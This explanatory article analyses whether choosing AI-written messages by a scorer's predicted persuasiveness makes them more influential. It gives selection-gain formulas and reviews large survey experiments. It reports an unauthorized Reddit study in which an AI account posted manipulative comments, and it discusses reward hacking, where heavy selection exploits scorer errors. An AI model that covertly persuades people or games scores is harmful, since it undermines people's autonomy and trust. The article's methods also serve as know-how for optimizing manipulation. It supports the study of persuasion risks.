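# Does choosing AI-written messages by predicted persuasiveness make them more influential?

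## What does it mean to select messages by predicted persuasiveness?

To select messages by predicted persuasiveness, a sender has a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write several versions of a message. A second program or a person estimates how strongly each version would influence the reader, and the sender uses the version with the highest estimate. Political campaigns and covert influence operations already use artificial intelligence (AI) to hold two-way text conversations with voters, according to reports cited in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026).

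Language models persuade fairly well without a selection step. Anyone who adds one, or worries about others adding one, needs to know how much more persuasive it makes the messages. This is hard to find out because many studies change several things at once and report their combined effect.

### One reply out of twelve

Suppose a campaign wants to raise support for a British target of net zero carbon emissions by 2050. A woman tells its chatbot that the policy will push up her heating bill. With selection switched on, the following happens before she sees an answer:

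1. The language model receives the conversation so far and an instruction to argue for the policy, and it writes twelve replies. They differ because the model picks its words partly at random. One reply cites the falling price of wind power, another brings up insulation grants, and several are near-copies of each other.
2. A scorer goes through the twelve replies and gives each one a number, its forecast of how far that reply would move her opinion.
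3. The system sends her the reply with the highest number and discards the other eleven.
4. She writes back, and the system starts again with twelve new replies.

Each of the twelve replies is a candidate, one of several messages that the model generates for the same occasion. The scorer is whatever predicts how persuasive each candidate will be. Best-of-k selection means generating k candidates, here twelve, and sending the one the scorer ranks highest. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used this procedure with twelve candidates per turn in one experiment and twenty in another.

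Scorers include reward models and LLM (large language model) judges. A reward model is trained on records of past outcomes, in this case how far people's opinions moved after earlier conversations. An LLM judge is an ordinary language model prompted to pick the better message. It has had no such training, so its choice depends on what it learned about persuasion from general text. In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026), for example, a model reasons about each message under six persuasion strategies, scores it from 1 to 10 on each, and averages the six scores. The message with the higher average is the predicted winner.

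A judge can also compare candidates in pairs. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an extended abstract by University of Zurich researchers, reports a Reddit experiment in which sixteen candidate comments went through a single-elimination tournament and a semi-automated account posted the winner. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* describes the experiment as unauthorized. A person can also be the scorer, as when a campaign manager reads several drafts and picks one.

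### Five ways to raise influence

Selection is one of five changes that can make AI-written messages more influential.

A sender can start with a better base model, because some models write better arguments than others from the same instructions. "Base model" here means the model that writes the messages, without any training or selection aimed at persuasion.

A better prompt changes the model's instructions but not the model itself. Hackenburg and Tappin's team wrote eight prompts. In one they told the model to lead with facts and evidence, in another to tell stories, and in a third little more than to be as persuasive as possible.

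Training on persuasive examples changes the model that writes the messages. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect conversations that changed people's minds and adjust the model to produce similar text. Every later reply comes from the altered model, whether or not anyone ranks its output.

Personalization uses information about the recipient, such as her age, her party or her own explanation of her view. The sender can give this information to the writing model, the scorer or both. If the scorer has it, it predicts what will persuade her instead of people in general, so the sender is personalizing and selecting in the same step.

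Selection means picking from finished messages by their predicted persuasiveness, without changing the writing model or its instructions. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), a theoretical paper, distinguishes using a reward model to pick from finished outputs from using the same reward model to train the writing model. A reward model that ranks every output correctly is always optimal for picking, but it can be worse for training than a less accurate one.

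Published labels often blur these distinctions. Hackenburg and Tappin's team use "persuasion post-training" for supervised fine-tuning, for selection by a reward model, and for the two together. The name is a little misleading for selection, because only the scoring model is trained. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) uses the same label for a method that draws candidates from a fine-tuned model and has a second trained model choose among them. Readers could not tell from a single figure for the combined method whether the fine-tuning or the selection produced the effect.

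Personalization gets mixed up with other changes in the same way. *Successive Training Stages* also summarizes an experiment by Salvi and colleagues with 900 participants, in which GPT-4 with personal information raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2 per cent compared with a human persuader who had no such information. Because both the persuader and the information differ, the comparison can show whether a personalized AI beats an ordinary human, but not how much the personal information contributed.

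### The comparison that isolates selection

To measure what selection adds, a study has to keep the other four things constant. It uses one base model and one prompt, and randomly assigns people from the same audience to two groups. People in one group receive a candidate drawn at random, and people in the other receive the highest-scoring candidate. If the groups are large enough, any difference in their opinions afterwards comes from the selection.

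When a chatbot writes twelve replies independently from the same prompt, a random one of them is statistically no different from a single reply written alone. An ordinary chatbot that sends its first reply can therefore serve as the random group, provided that it is the same chatbot, with the same prompt, as in the group that gets selected replies.

Two quantities follow from this design. The persuasive effect is the difference in average opinion between people who received a message and a control group who did not. The selection gain is the persuasive effect of selected messages minus the persuasive effect of unselected messages from the same model and prompt. Write S for the average opinion after selected messages, R for the average after randomly drawn ones, and C for the average in the control group. Then

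selection gain = (S − C) − (R − C) = S − R.

In an invented example, the control group averages 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, the random group 57 and the selected group 59. The persuasive effects are then 7 and 9 points, and the selection gain is 2 points. Because the gain is the difference between the selected and random groups, a study can measure it without a control group. Hackenburg and Tappin's team left the control group out when they estimated the effect of their reward model. They needed it to compare the gain with the effect the messages already had.

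Other comparisons mismeasure the effect of selection. Comparing selected AI messages with human-written ones mixes the effect of selection with the base model's writing skill. Comparing the highest-scored candidate with the lowest-scored one exaggerates the gain, because a sender without a scorer would get an average candidate.

If the candidates come from several prompts, the scorer is partly choosing between prompts, and a sender could have gained some of the benefit of selection by finding the best prompt once and reusing it. The reward model in the 2025 study chose only among replies to a single prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this isolates what selection adds beyond the prompt, but also gives the scorer less variety, so choosing across prompts could well do better.

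A scorer may favour longer replies or replies with more facts. The extra length or facts are then part of the selection gain, because selection works through them, so it would be a mistake to hold message content constant when measuring that gain. If the system selects at every turn of a conversation, the gain is the effect of the whole series of choices, not of any single reply.

The same design is used outside persuasion. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports a test with eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which compared a reward model's pick with a response chosen at random. Every method chose from the same eight responses, so none could benefit from a lucky batch. But two other reward models judged the responses. A claim about influence needs human readers in that role, because a message that another model scores highly may not change readers' views.

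### How studies measure influence

The most informative measure is opinion change against a control group. In the 2025 study, participants answered three questions about a policy before and after a conversation with an AI, each on a scale from 0 to 100: whether they supported it, whether it was a bad idea (reverse-scored), and whether it would have good consequences. The control group also talked with an AI, but about topics such as cats, dogs or office work. A control group is necessary because people's answers change when someone asks them the same question twice. They reconsider, forget their first answer, or have just spent several minutes writing out their reasons. Subtracting the control group's average change removes this effect.

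The result is in percentage points (pp) of the scale. An effect of 8 pp means that the average answer was 8 points higher, not that 8 per cent of people changed their minds. Everyone may have moved 8 points, or one person in ten may have moved 80 and the rest not at all. Some studies separately report how often persuasion worked. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI with two measures, a "shift value" for the size of the opinion change and a success rate for how often persuasion worked. A method could raise one of these without changing the other.

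Forums provide votes and awards that can serve as measures of persuasion. On Reddit's ChangeMyView, where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, the poster can give a delta to a comment that changed their view. *Can AI Change Your View?* reports the share of comments that earned one. A delta is a more natural measure than a survey answer because it is given publicly by someone who asked for counterarguments. But it doesn't show how much the poster's view changed, since a slight shift and a complete reversal earn the same delta. There also can't be a control group that receives no message, because a delta can only be given to a comment, so the baseline is other people's comments.

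Clicks and donations are measures of behaviour. A click shows that a message caught someone's attention, but people may click on a link because they disagree with it. Donations are better evidence of influence, though they also depend on what people can afford and how much they already cared about the cause. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. Their experiments on political attitudes, which used the same kind of AI, measured effects in points on an opinion scale.

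Finally, a study can ask people or models how persuasive a text seems. Participants in the 2025 study rated the statement that their conversation partner "made strong arguments", again from 0 to 100. This rating is easy to confuse with the opinion questions because they share a format, but it measures what participants thought of the arguments rather than their views on the issue. A reader can admire an argument and keep her view, or shift towards a position whose advocate she found tiresome.

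No formula converts one of these measures into another, because they count different things (average position, share of people, money, impressions) and use different baselines. Outperforming a control group that saw no message is easier than outperforming a human rival. Converting deltas to opinion points would require a study that recorded both for the same messages and readers, and even then the conversion might hold only on the forum where it was measured. Across studies, we can compare the direction of the results and, with caution, their rough size relative to the unselected messages in the same study.

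### Points and per cent

A selection gain can sound much larger when it is reported as a relative increase than as a difference in percentage points. If unselected messages have a persuasive effect of 6 percentage points and selected ones have an effect of 9 percentage points, the selection gain is 3 percentage points, which is also a 50 per cent increase.

The example is close to a real one. The smallest model to which Hackenburg and colleagues applied selection in 2025 was Llama-3.1-8B. Its effect rose from 5.93 to 8.97 pp when a reward model chose its replies. That gain of 3.04 points, or 51 per cent, matches the "as much as 51%" that their abstract credits to post-training. For a stronger model with a starting effect of 12 pp, the same 3 points would be a rise of only 25 per cent. A percentage gain therefore means little without the starting effect, and a gain in points is safer to apply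 to another model.

Reporting results as odds can also make effects seem larger than they are. The 81.2 per cent in Salvi and colleagues' experiment is a rise in odds, the ratio of successes to failures. If the odds start even, this rise takes the chance of success from 50 to 64.4 per cent, or 14.4 points. *Successive Training Stages* also gives 64.4 per cent as GPT-4's success rate with personal information, so the two figures appear to be the same result expressed in different units.

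### Kinds of study

Several kinds of study provide evidence on selection, but only some include a group that received unselected messages from the same model.

| Kind of study | Who or what selects | What it measures | Unselected comparison group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Reward model | Opinion from 0 to 100, against a control group | Yes: same models and prompts |
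| Reddit experiment, *Can AI Change Your View?* | LLM judge | Share of comments that earn a delta | No: human commenters only |
| Selection by people | Experts, campaign staff or lay readers | Opinion, ratings or donations | Only if the study also sends randomly drawn drafts |
| Live trials | Results from earlier recipients | Clicks, donations or opinion | Only if random versions keep running beside the winner |
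| Personalization tests | Usually nobody; the writing model gets personal data | Opinion or success rate | A generic message, which isolates personalization instead |
| Prediction tests, such as *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* | A model ranks messages but sends none | Agreement with a known winner | No: nobody receives a selected message |

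## How much could selection add in principle?

The gain from selection depends on how much the candidate messages differ in their real effect on the reader, how accurately the scorer ranks them by that effect, and how many there are. Under some simplifying assumptions, the gain is the product of three numbers, one for each factor.

### The formula

Suppose a language model writes k replies to the same person at one point in a conversation. Each reply has a true effect, which is how much it would change the person's opinion if sent. Assume that the true effects follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of μ and a standard deviation of s, which is roughly the typical distance from the average. A sender who picks a reply at random gets an average effect of μ.

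The scorer then rates the replies. Its scores may be on any scale, so convert them to standard units, in which the average reply scores 0 and a reply one standard deviation above the average scores 1. Let r be the correlation between the scores and the true effects. It is 0 for a scorer that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Assume also that scores and true effects are jointly normal. This means that the expected true effect rises with the score along a straight line, with the same scatter around the line everywhere. A reply with a score of z then has an expected true effect of

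μ + r × s × z.

The system sends the reply with the highest score. Write m(k) for the average of the highest of k independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The winning reply has an average score of m(k), and therefore an average true effect of μ + r × s × m(k). Subtracting μ, the result of picking at random, leaves

selection gain = r × s × m(k).

No simple formula gives m(k) for every k. Teichroew published precise tables for up to 20 draws in 1956, and *Optimizing for Rotisserie Fantasy Basketball* (2025) copies values from them. Larger values of k need numerical integration. The table below shows m(k) and the resulting gain when s is 2 pp.

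| Candidates (k) | m(k) | Gain if r = 0.4 | Gain if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.5 pp | 0.9 pp |
| 12 | 1.63 | 1.3 pp | 2.6 pp |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.4 pp | 2.8 pp |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.5 pp | 3.0 pp |
| 32 | 2.07 | 1.7 pp | 3.3 pp |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.0 pp | 4.0 pp |

With 16 candidates and a correlation of 0.4, for example, the gain is 0.4 × 2 × 1.77, or about 1.4 pp.

Both inputs are assumptions, and an s of 2 pp may be too high. With that s, two random replies from the same prompt would differ in effect by about 2.3 pp on average. Hackenburg and colleagues found a gap of the same size (2.29 pp) between their best prompt, which told the model to use facts and evidence, and a plain instruction to be persuasive.

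Both s and r must describe candidates written for the same occasion. Some people are easier to persuade than others, and some issues are easier to argue, but all sixteen candidates share the same person and issue, so these differences do not help the scorer choose among them. If true effects have a standard deviation of 4 pp across all conversations, and the effects of candidates within one conversation correlate at 0.75, then s is 4 × √(1 − 0.75), or 2 pp. Similarly, a reward model may predict opinion change well across a whole dataset because it identifies persuadable people, but if it cannot rank two replies to the same person, its r is zero for this purpose.

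### What limits the gain

Extra candidates soon add little. Going from one candidate to two gives about a third of the gain from going to 16. Doubling from 16 to 32 adds only about 0.25 pp in the example, and getting twice the gain of 16 candidates would take almost 3,000. Gains slow because m(k) can never exceed √(2 log k), which grows extremely slowly. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a mathematics paper on random graphs, gives this bound and notes that it also holds for correlated draws.

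Improving the scorer increases the gain far more than adding candidates does. Doubling the scorer's correlation, r, doubles the gain at any number of candidates. A scorer with a correlation of 0.1 gains about 0.35 pp from sixteen candidates, which is less than a scorer with a correlation of 0.4 gains from two. A sender with a poor scorer therefore wastes most of the computing used to generate extra candidates.

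The gain is also proportional to s. If the base model gives nearly the same answer every time, even a perfect scorer can add little. Selection added less to commercial models than to open ones, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this may be because the commercial models write more consistent replies. A sender could raise s by asking for more varied candidates, but this would help only if the variety didn't lower the average, μ.

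### Choosing by tournament

Comparing two messages is often easier for an LLM judge than scoring each one. The Reddit experiment used such comparisons in a single-elimination tournament. In the usual procedure, described in *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025), a program pairs the candidates at random, the judge compares each pair, and the winners advance until one is left. Sixteen candidates need 15 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 120. Knockouts need less computation because they avoid comparing every pair, according to *Joint Consistency* (2026).

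In a knockout tournament, one wrong verdict against the best candidate eliminates it. With sixteen candidates, the best one has to win four rounds. If it wins each with probability 0.7, it comes first with probability 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent, about four times the 6 per cent chance of finding it by picking at random. A fixed 0.7 is a simplification, since opponents in later rounds tend to be stronger. But a candidate that beats the best one is often good itself, so missing the best candidate 76 per cent of the time reduces the persuasive effect less than it might seem.

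The earlier example's assumptions imply a win rate of about 0.7, because a scorer with a correlation of 0.4 would rank the best of sixteen candidates above a random rival about that often. If the judge always picks the message with the higher underlying score, the tournament and a full ranking produce the same winner, and the gain formula applies unchanged. The gain is smaller if the judge's verdicts are partly random.

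Repeating each comparison can reduce random errors. With three independent verdicts per match and a majority rule, a win rate of 0.7 becomes 0.78, and the best candidate comes first 38 per cent of the time. But the same model is likely to repeat its mistakes, so real verdicts won't be independent. Another option is to make each comparison more accurate. *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that knockouts on exam questions worked better when the judge reasoned step by step before choosing. Careful reasoning can expose a wrong exam answer, but it is less clear that it helps a model predict what will persuade a voter.

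### Why the winner disappoints

The scorer's forecast for the winning message is usually too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect its value to fall short of that estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased. In one example, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so it overstates the chosen option's value by 0.85 on average.

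The same thing happens with messages. Suppose each score is the true effect plus an independent error. If s is 2 pp and r is 0.4, the scores have a standard deviation of 5 pp, and most of their variance is error. The top score out of sixteen is about 8.8 pp above the average, but the message with that score is only about 1.4 pp better than average. A campaign that expected the full 8.8 pp would overestimate its gain from selection about sixfold.

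The exaggeration is worst when the candidates are close in quality. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some faulty simulation results but kept the conclusion that the chosen option falls short of its estimate by less when the true values are further apart. If a base model writes messages of very similar quality, the gain from choosing among them is therefore small, and the exaggeration is large relative to that gain.

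Statisticians can correct the forecast by pulling each estimate towards the average, more strongly when the estimates are noisy. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, points out that Smith and Winkler used a method of this kind, hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as did a similar paper a year later. Training a reward model to minimise prediction error has some of the same effect, because it penalises large forecasts that turn out wrong. When all the scores are equally noisy, the correction leaves their order unchanged, so the sender sends the same message but expects less from it. The gain from selection therefore has to be measured on new readers rather than taken from the scores.

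### When heavy selection backfires

The formula assumes that a higher score always means a better message on average, so the gain never falls as k grows. With real scorers, this assumption can fail for the highest scores. For example, a scorer may have learned from past conversations that replies with more statistics are more persuasive. The top-scoring reply out of 12 would have a few more statistics than usual, which probably helps. The top-scoring reply out of 10,000 may be so dense with statistics that nobody would finish reading it. The scorer's training data contained hardly any replies like that, so its prediction is mostly extrapolation.

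Researchers call this reward hacking. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly general conditions, the true quality of the selected output changes direction at most once as the number of candidates grows. It may only rise, only fall, fall and then rise, or rise and then fall. In the last case, generating more candidates beyond the peak, which they call the hacking threshold, makes the output worse even though its score keeps improving.

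The threshold can be low. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which performance deteriorated beyond 16 candidates. The preference labels had 25 per cent noise, about as much as human annotators disagree.

The gain from selection depends partly on how much data the scorer was trained on. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) model the problem much as this section does, as a choice among independent normal draws using an imperfect scorer. They prove that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of pairwise comparisons in the scorer's training data and K measures how far selection moves the output away from what the model would normally write. For best-of-k selection, K is about log k − (k − 1)/k. Once K exceeds roughly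 log M, adding more candidates no longer increases the achievable gain.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human readers. They trained much smaller scorers on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons, then tried up to 8,192 candidates per prompt with each scorer and recorded the highest true gain. That gain closely followed √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well and a straight line far worse, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. If √log M is right, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the highest gain by only about 40 per cent.

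A sender can also guard against reward hacking by favouring messages the model might plausibly have written anyway. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) presents a version of best-of-N that does this and, in theory, doesn't get worse as the number of candidates grows.

These results concern general answer quality, so they don't show where the threshold lies for persuasion. With 12 to 20 candidates, though, the winner is still a fairly ordinary reply, typically scoring in the top 5 to 8 per cent of what the model writes anyway. Exploiting errors in the scores is a bigger worry when choosing among thousands of candidates.

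### Choosing at every turn

The formula describes a single choice, but in a conversation the system chooses again at every turn, which could make selection considerably stronger. Hackenburg and colleagues report an average of seven turns. If seven turns contribute equally and independently to a total standard deviation of 2 pp, each has a standard deviation of 2/√7, or 0.76 pp. With r at 0.4 and sixteen candidates at each turn, the gain is 0.53 pp per turn and 3.7 pp over the conversation. Choosing once among sixteen complete conversations would gain only 1.4 pp.

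But r is probably lower than 0.4 for a single turn. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model to predict the final outcome from a conversation up to some point, and much of that outcome depends on things other than the next reply, including everything either side writes later. If r is 0.15, the total gain drops back to 1.4 pp.

The turns also affect each other. A second reply full of statistics may add less than the first, and the reader's response to one selected reply shapes the next set of candidates. The reward model was trained on conversations without selection, so each choice can also move the conversation further from its training data. For a whole conversation, the formula is useful for identifying what matters, but not for forecasting the effect.

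### How large an experiment has to be

Gains of one or two points are hard to detect, because people's opinions vary for many reasons besides the message. For a test that compares two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ².

Here δ is the gain to detect and σ is the residual standard deviation, the spread in final opinions that remains after accounting for people's initial opinions. The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gain if it is real (the study's power).

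If σ is 20 points, a researcher needs about 9,800 people per group, or nearly 20,000 in total, to detect a gain of 0.8 pp, the gain Hackenburg and colleagues measured for commercial models in one of their studies. A σ of 20 is somewhat cautious. Another comparison from the same project, with about 3,600 people, had a standard error of 0.51 points, which implies a σ of about 15 if the groups were of similar size. That would reduce the requirement to about 5,500 people per group.

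Halving the gain quadruples the number of people needed to detect it, so a gain of 0.4 pp would need about 39,000 people per group at a σ of 20. A study with 500 people per group has 80 per cent power only for gains of at least about 3.5 pp, which is also the most that a perfect scorer could achieve with sixteen candidates in the example above. If such a study finds no significant difference, selection may still add a point or two.

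## What did the largest controlled test of selection find?

Hackenburg and colleagues found that selection made two open models clearly more persuasive, by an average of 2.32 percentage points (pp), and commercial chat models only slightly more persuasive, by 0.63 pp. The study, released as a preprint in July 2025 and published in *Science* that December, had enough participants to detect average gains of about 1 pp.

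### Three experiments

The researchers ran three preregistered survey experiments with UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants explained in writing their opinion on a political issue and then talked with an AI that argued for a set position. They had to stay for two turns to earn a fixed fee and could continue for up to ten. The average conversation lasted about nine minutes.

Study 1 (29,560 participants) compared models of different sizes without using selection, and produced the conversations that the researchers later used as training data. At its one-month follow-up, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained, but this can't show whether a gain from selection lasts. Study 2 (27,605 participants) tested selection and supervised fine-tuning on two open models, and selection alone on three commercial ones. Study 3 (19,812 participants) tested selection on four commercial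 models. Studies 2 and 3 covered 697 issues, and Study 1 added ten more, for a total of 707.

Only about 41,000 of the widely quoted 76,977 participants were in the groups used to measure the effect of selection. The total also counts repeat participants more than once; 42,357 different people took part.

### How the scorer worked

The scorer was a reward model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the researchers fine-tuned on 56,283 conversations from Study 1. They made partial versions of each conversation, containing the first turn, the first two turns, and so on. The model had to predict from each version how persuasive the whole conversation would be.

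The researchers also trained the model to predict whether the participant gave the latest message a thumbs-up, what they would write next, and how they would rate the conversation for enjoyment, learning, strength of argument and empathy. These related tasks were meant to prevent overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and then does badly on new ones.

The scorer chose among 12 candidates per turn in Study 2 and 20 in Study 3. It also received personal details, such as the participant's age and party, in a random half of conversations.

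This task was hard to learn from the available data. Each training conversation contained only one reply per turn, so the data did not include the outcomes of alternative replies to the same person. The scorer could learn which replies persuade only by comparing conversations with different people, whose opinions also changed for many other reasons.

### A clear gain for the open models

The two open models were Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta offers for download. They have 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. The researchers trained the raw versions of both on the same 100,000 general conversations instead of using Meta's own chat versions.

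They then tested each model with neither method, with fine-tuning only, with selection only, and with both. The table gives the persuasive effect of each version in percentage points.

| Model | Neither | Fine-tuning only | Selection only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.93 | 6.72 | 8.97 | 9.07 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.64 | 7.81 | 9.76 | 9.93 |

Averaged over both models, selection added 2.32 pp to a baseline of 7.3 pp (95 per cent confidence interval 1.89 to 2.75). Fine-tuning added 0.26 pp, which could easily be due to chance. Selection added about as much with fine-tuning as without it (p = 0.56 for the interaction).

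The abstract's "51%" matches the 8B model's gain from selection alone, which is the highest of the available figures. The same calculation gives 28 per cent for the 405B model, 32 per cent for the two models together, and 6 per cent for the commercial models. The 8B gain is also less certain than the average. With about 1,600 people in each group, its 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 2 to 4 percentage points.

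Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that selection made the 8B model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model, which had an effect of 8.55 pp in the same study. They argue from this that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems. But the scorer, which rated twelve candidates at every turn, was also a version of GPT-4o. The experiment therefore doesn't show what someone could do with a small model alone, which would have to be tested with a small scorer.

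Some participants dropped out before giving a final opinion, which can distort a comparison if more leave one group than the other. The researchers checked this by assuming that everyone who left had kept their original opinion. Under that assumption, the gain fell only from 2.32 to 2.22 pp for the Llama models and from 0.63 to 0.56 pp for the commercial models.

### Why fine-tuning added so little

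Fine-tuning did surprisingly badly, given that its training examples came from the same pool of conversations as the scorer's. To find good examples, the researchers first dropped the conversations with the weakest models. They then predicted each participant's final opinion from their initial opinion, the issue and their background, and kept the quarter of conversations where the participant ended up furthest above the prediction. They trained the Llama models on 9,270 of these.

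These "successful" conversations may have been barely better than average. After accounting for initial opinions, final opinions in this study had a standard deviation of about 15 pp. If the quality of the AI's arguments accounted for a standard deviation of only 2 pp, the top quarter of conversations by outcome would be only about 0.3 pp more persuasive than average, because most would be there due to the participant rather than what the AI wrote. A model that imitated them perfectly would gain about that much. The scorer trained on failures as well as successes, and on six times as many conversations, so it had a better chance of learning what makes a message persuasive.

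The fine-tuning comparison is also flawed because the fine-tuned models differed from the others in their instructions as well as their training. According to the supplement, the researchers randomly assigned the eight persuasion prompts only in the groups without fine-tuning, and the group sizes confirm this. In Study 2, the eight prompts were on average about 0.5 pp more persuasive than a plain instruction to be persuasive. If the fine-tuned models received only the plain instruction, the true benefit of fine-tuning could be closer to 0.7 pp than 0.26 pp. The selection result doesn't have this problem, because each selected group had the same kind of instructions as its unselected counterpart.

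Fine-tuning did better in an October 2026 paper, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. Its 835 US participants read a short text on each of ten issues, such as statehood for Puerto Rico or whether to keep the penny, and rated their agreement before and after each text. There were five groups of 156 to 176 people. One group read neutral one-sentence statements, and the other four read texts tailored to their personal profiles, written by either GPT-4 or one of three versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

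The three Llama versions were successive stages of training. The first was trained on conspiracy websites. The second added supervised fine-tuning on persuasive arguments. The third added preference optimization, which used pairs of arguments for the same claim to make the model more likely to produce the one that changed people's minds more.

On the paper's own scale, average agreement rose by 0.103 with the conspiracy model and by 0.178 with the fine-tuned model (p = 0.006). With preference optimization, it rose by 0.185, but chance could easily explain the difference from the fine-tuned model. Agreement rose by 0.056 with the neutral statements.

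The comparison here is quite different from the one behind the 2025 result, so the apparent contradiction between them may not be real. The fine-tuned model beat a model that had learned to write like a conspiracy website, and no group read texts from a Llama without that training. The researchers needed the conspiracy stage because the model otherwise refused to write persuasive texts. Fine-tuning on ordinary arguments may have mostly undone the damage from that stage. The researchers also changed the training instructions, from giving a helpful and honest opinion in the conspiracy stage to making a text more persuasive in the next.

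There are other reasons to trust this study less. It was much smaller and was not preregistered. Its GPT-4 texts, though personalized, did no better than the one-sentence neutral statements, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found that a single 200-word message from GPT-4o shifted opinions by about 6 percentage points. Its analyses are also inconsistent. A supplementary regression puts GPT-4 0.127 above the neutral statements at the median initial opinion, even though the two groups' averages are almost identical.

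The null result for preference optimization is also weak evidence. With about 175 people per group, the study could have missed a benefit of 0.2 standard deviations, and both training stages used the same collection of arguments. *Successive Training Stages* cites the 76,977-person study as support for fine-tuning, but the gain in that study came from selection.

### Almost nothing for the commercial models

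Developers train commercial models extensively before releasing them. The researchers couldn't fine-tune most of these models, so they tested selection alone. The table gives the persuasive effect in percentage points.

| Model | Study | Unselected | Selected | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2 | 8.38 | 8.09 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2 | 8.55 | 8.40 | −0.15 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2 | 11.44 | 11.50 | +0.06 |
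| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 3 | 8.62 | 8.89 | +0.27 |
| Grok-3 | 3 | 9.05 | 9.66 | +0.61 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 3 | 11.76 | 12.74 | +0.98 |
| GPT-4.5 | 3 | 10.51 | 11.78 | +1.27 |

The average gain from selection was −0.08 percentage points in Study 2 and +0.80 percentage points in Study 3. The precision-weighted average of the two is +0.63 percentage points (interval 0.21 to 1.05), on a baseline of 9.8 percentage points.

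The two studies are probably consistent despite their different results. Study 2 had only about 4,000 people in these groups, and its interval of −1.05 to +0.88 is compatible with the gain in Study 3. The individual rows are less precise, with margins of error of about ±1.7 pp for each gain in Study 2 and ±0.9 pp in Study 3, or ±1.4 pp for Grok-3. The increase from 12 to 20 candidates can't explain much of the difference, since by the formula from the previous section it should raise the gain by only about 15 per cent.

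The same formula also gives a rough estimate of how well selection worked. Dividing each gain by m(k) leaves r × s, where r is the correlation between the scorer's predictions and the candidates' true effects, and s is the spread in those effects. For the Llama models, a gain of 2.32 pp with 12 candidates implies that r × s is about 1.4 pp. For the commercial models, a gain of 0.80 pp with 20 candidates implies about 0.4 pp. If s were 2 pp in both cases, r would be about 0.7 for the Llama models and 0.2 for the commercial ones.

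These correlations treat the whole conversation as one choice, so they overstate how accurate the scorer needed to be. With seven choices per conversation, each contributing equally and independently, a correlation of about 0.27 per turn would be enough to produce the Llama result and 0.08 the commercial one.

The experiment measures only the product of r and s, so it doesn't show why the commercial models gained less. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that developers' training made the replies more consistent, which would mean a smaller s. They cite a comparison of how much the scores varied among each model's candidates, but this can't establish the cause, because scores would also vary little if the replies differed in ways the scorer couldn't detect.

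The tables rule out some alternative explanations. Much of the scorer's training data came from conversations with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so unfamiliarity with how commercial models write doesn't explain why that model gained almost nothing in either study. The commercial models also don't seem to have reached the limit of how far people will move, because selection still added about a point for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which had the highest starting effect of all.

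GPT-3.5 is probably the best evidence for the researchers' explanation. It started out about as persuasive as Llama 405B (8.38 against 7.64 pp), but selection added 2.12 pp to Llama's effect and nothing measurable to GPT-3.5's. So the difference in gains is more likely to come from how their developers had trained them. However, GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o gained the most of the commercial models, which I wouldn't expect if more polish always meant less variation to choose from.

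### Was the scorer just removing bad replies?

Small or roughly trained models sometimes write replies that miss the point, repeat themselves or contradict earlier ones. A strong scorer such as GPT-4o could spot those replies without any special ability to judge persuasiveness. So the gain for the Llama models might come from avoiding bad replies rather than finding especially persuasive ones.

Removing duds could plausibly account for the whole measured gain. If one reply in ten is a dud, 52 per cent of seven-turn conversations would contain at least one. If a dud makes a conversation 4.5 pp less persuasive, removing all of them would add about 2.3 pp, which matches the measured gain. This would also explain why the commercial models, which write few duds, gained so little.

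A direct test would include a group whose replies were chosen for general quality by a scorer not trained on opinion change. Neither study had such a group, and the unselected models served as the random group. In Studies 1 and 3, the researchers asked participants whether the AI's messages were coherent and on topic, but they didn't ask this in Study 2, which included the Llama models with selection.

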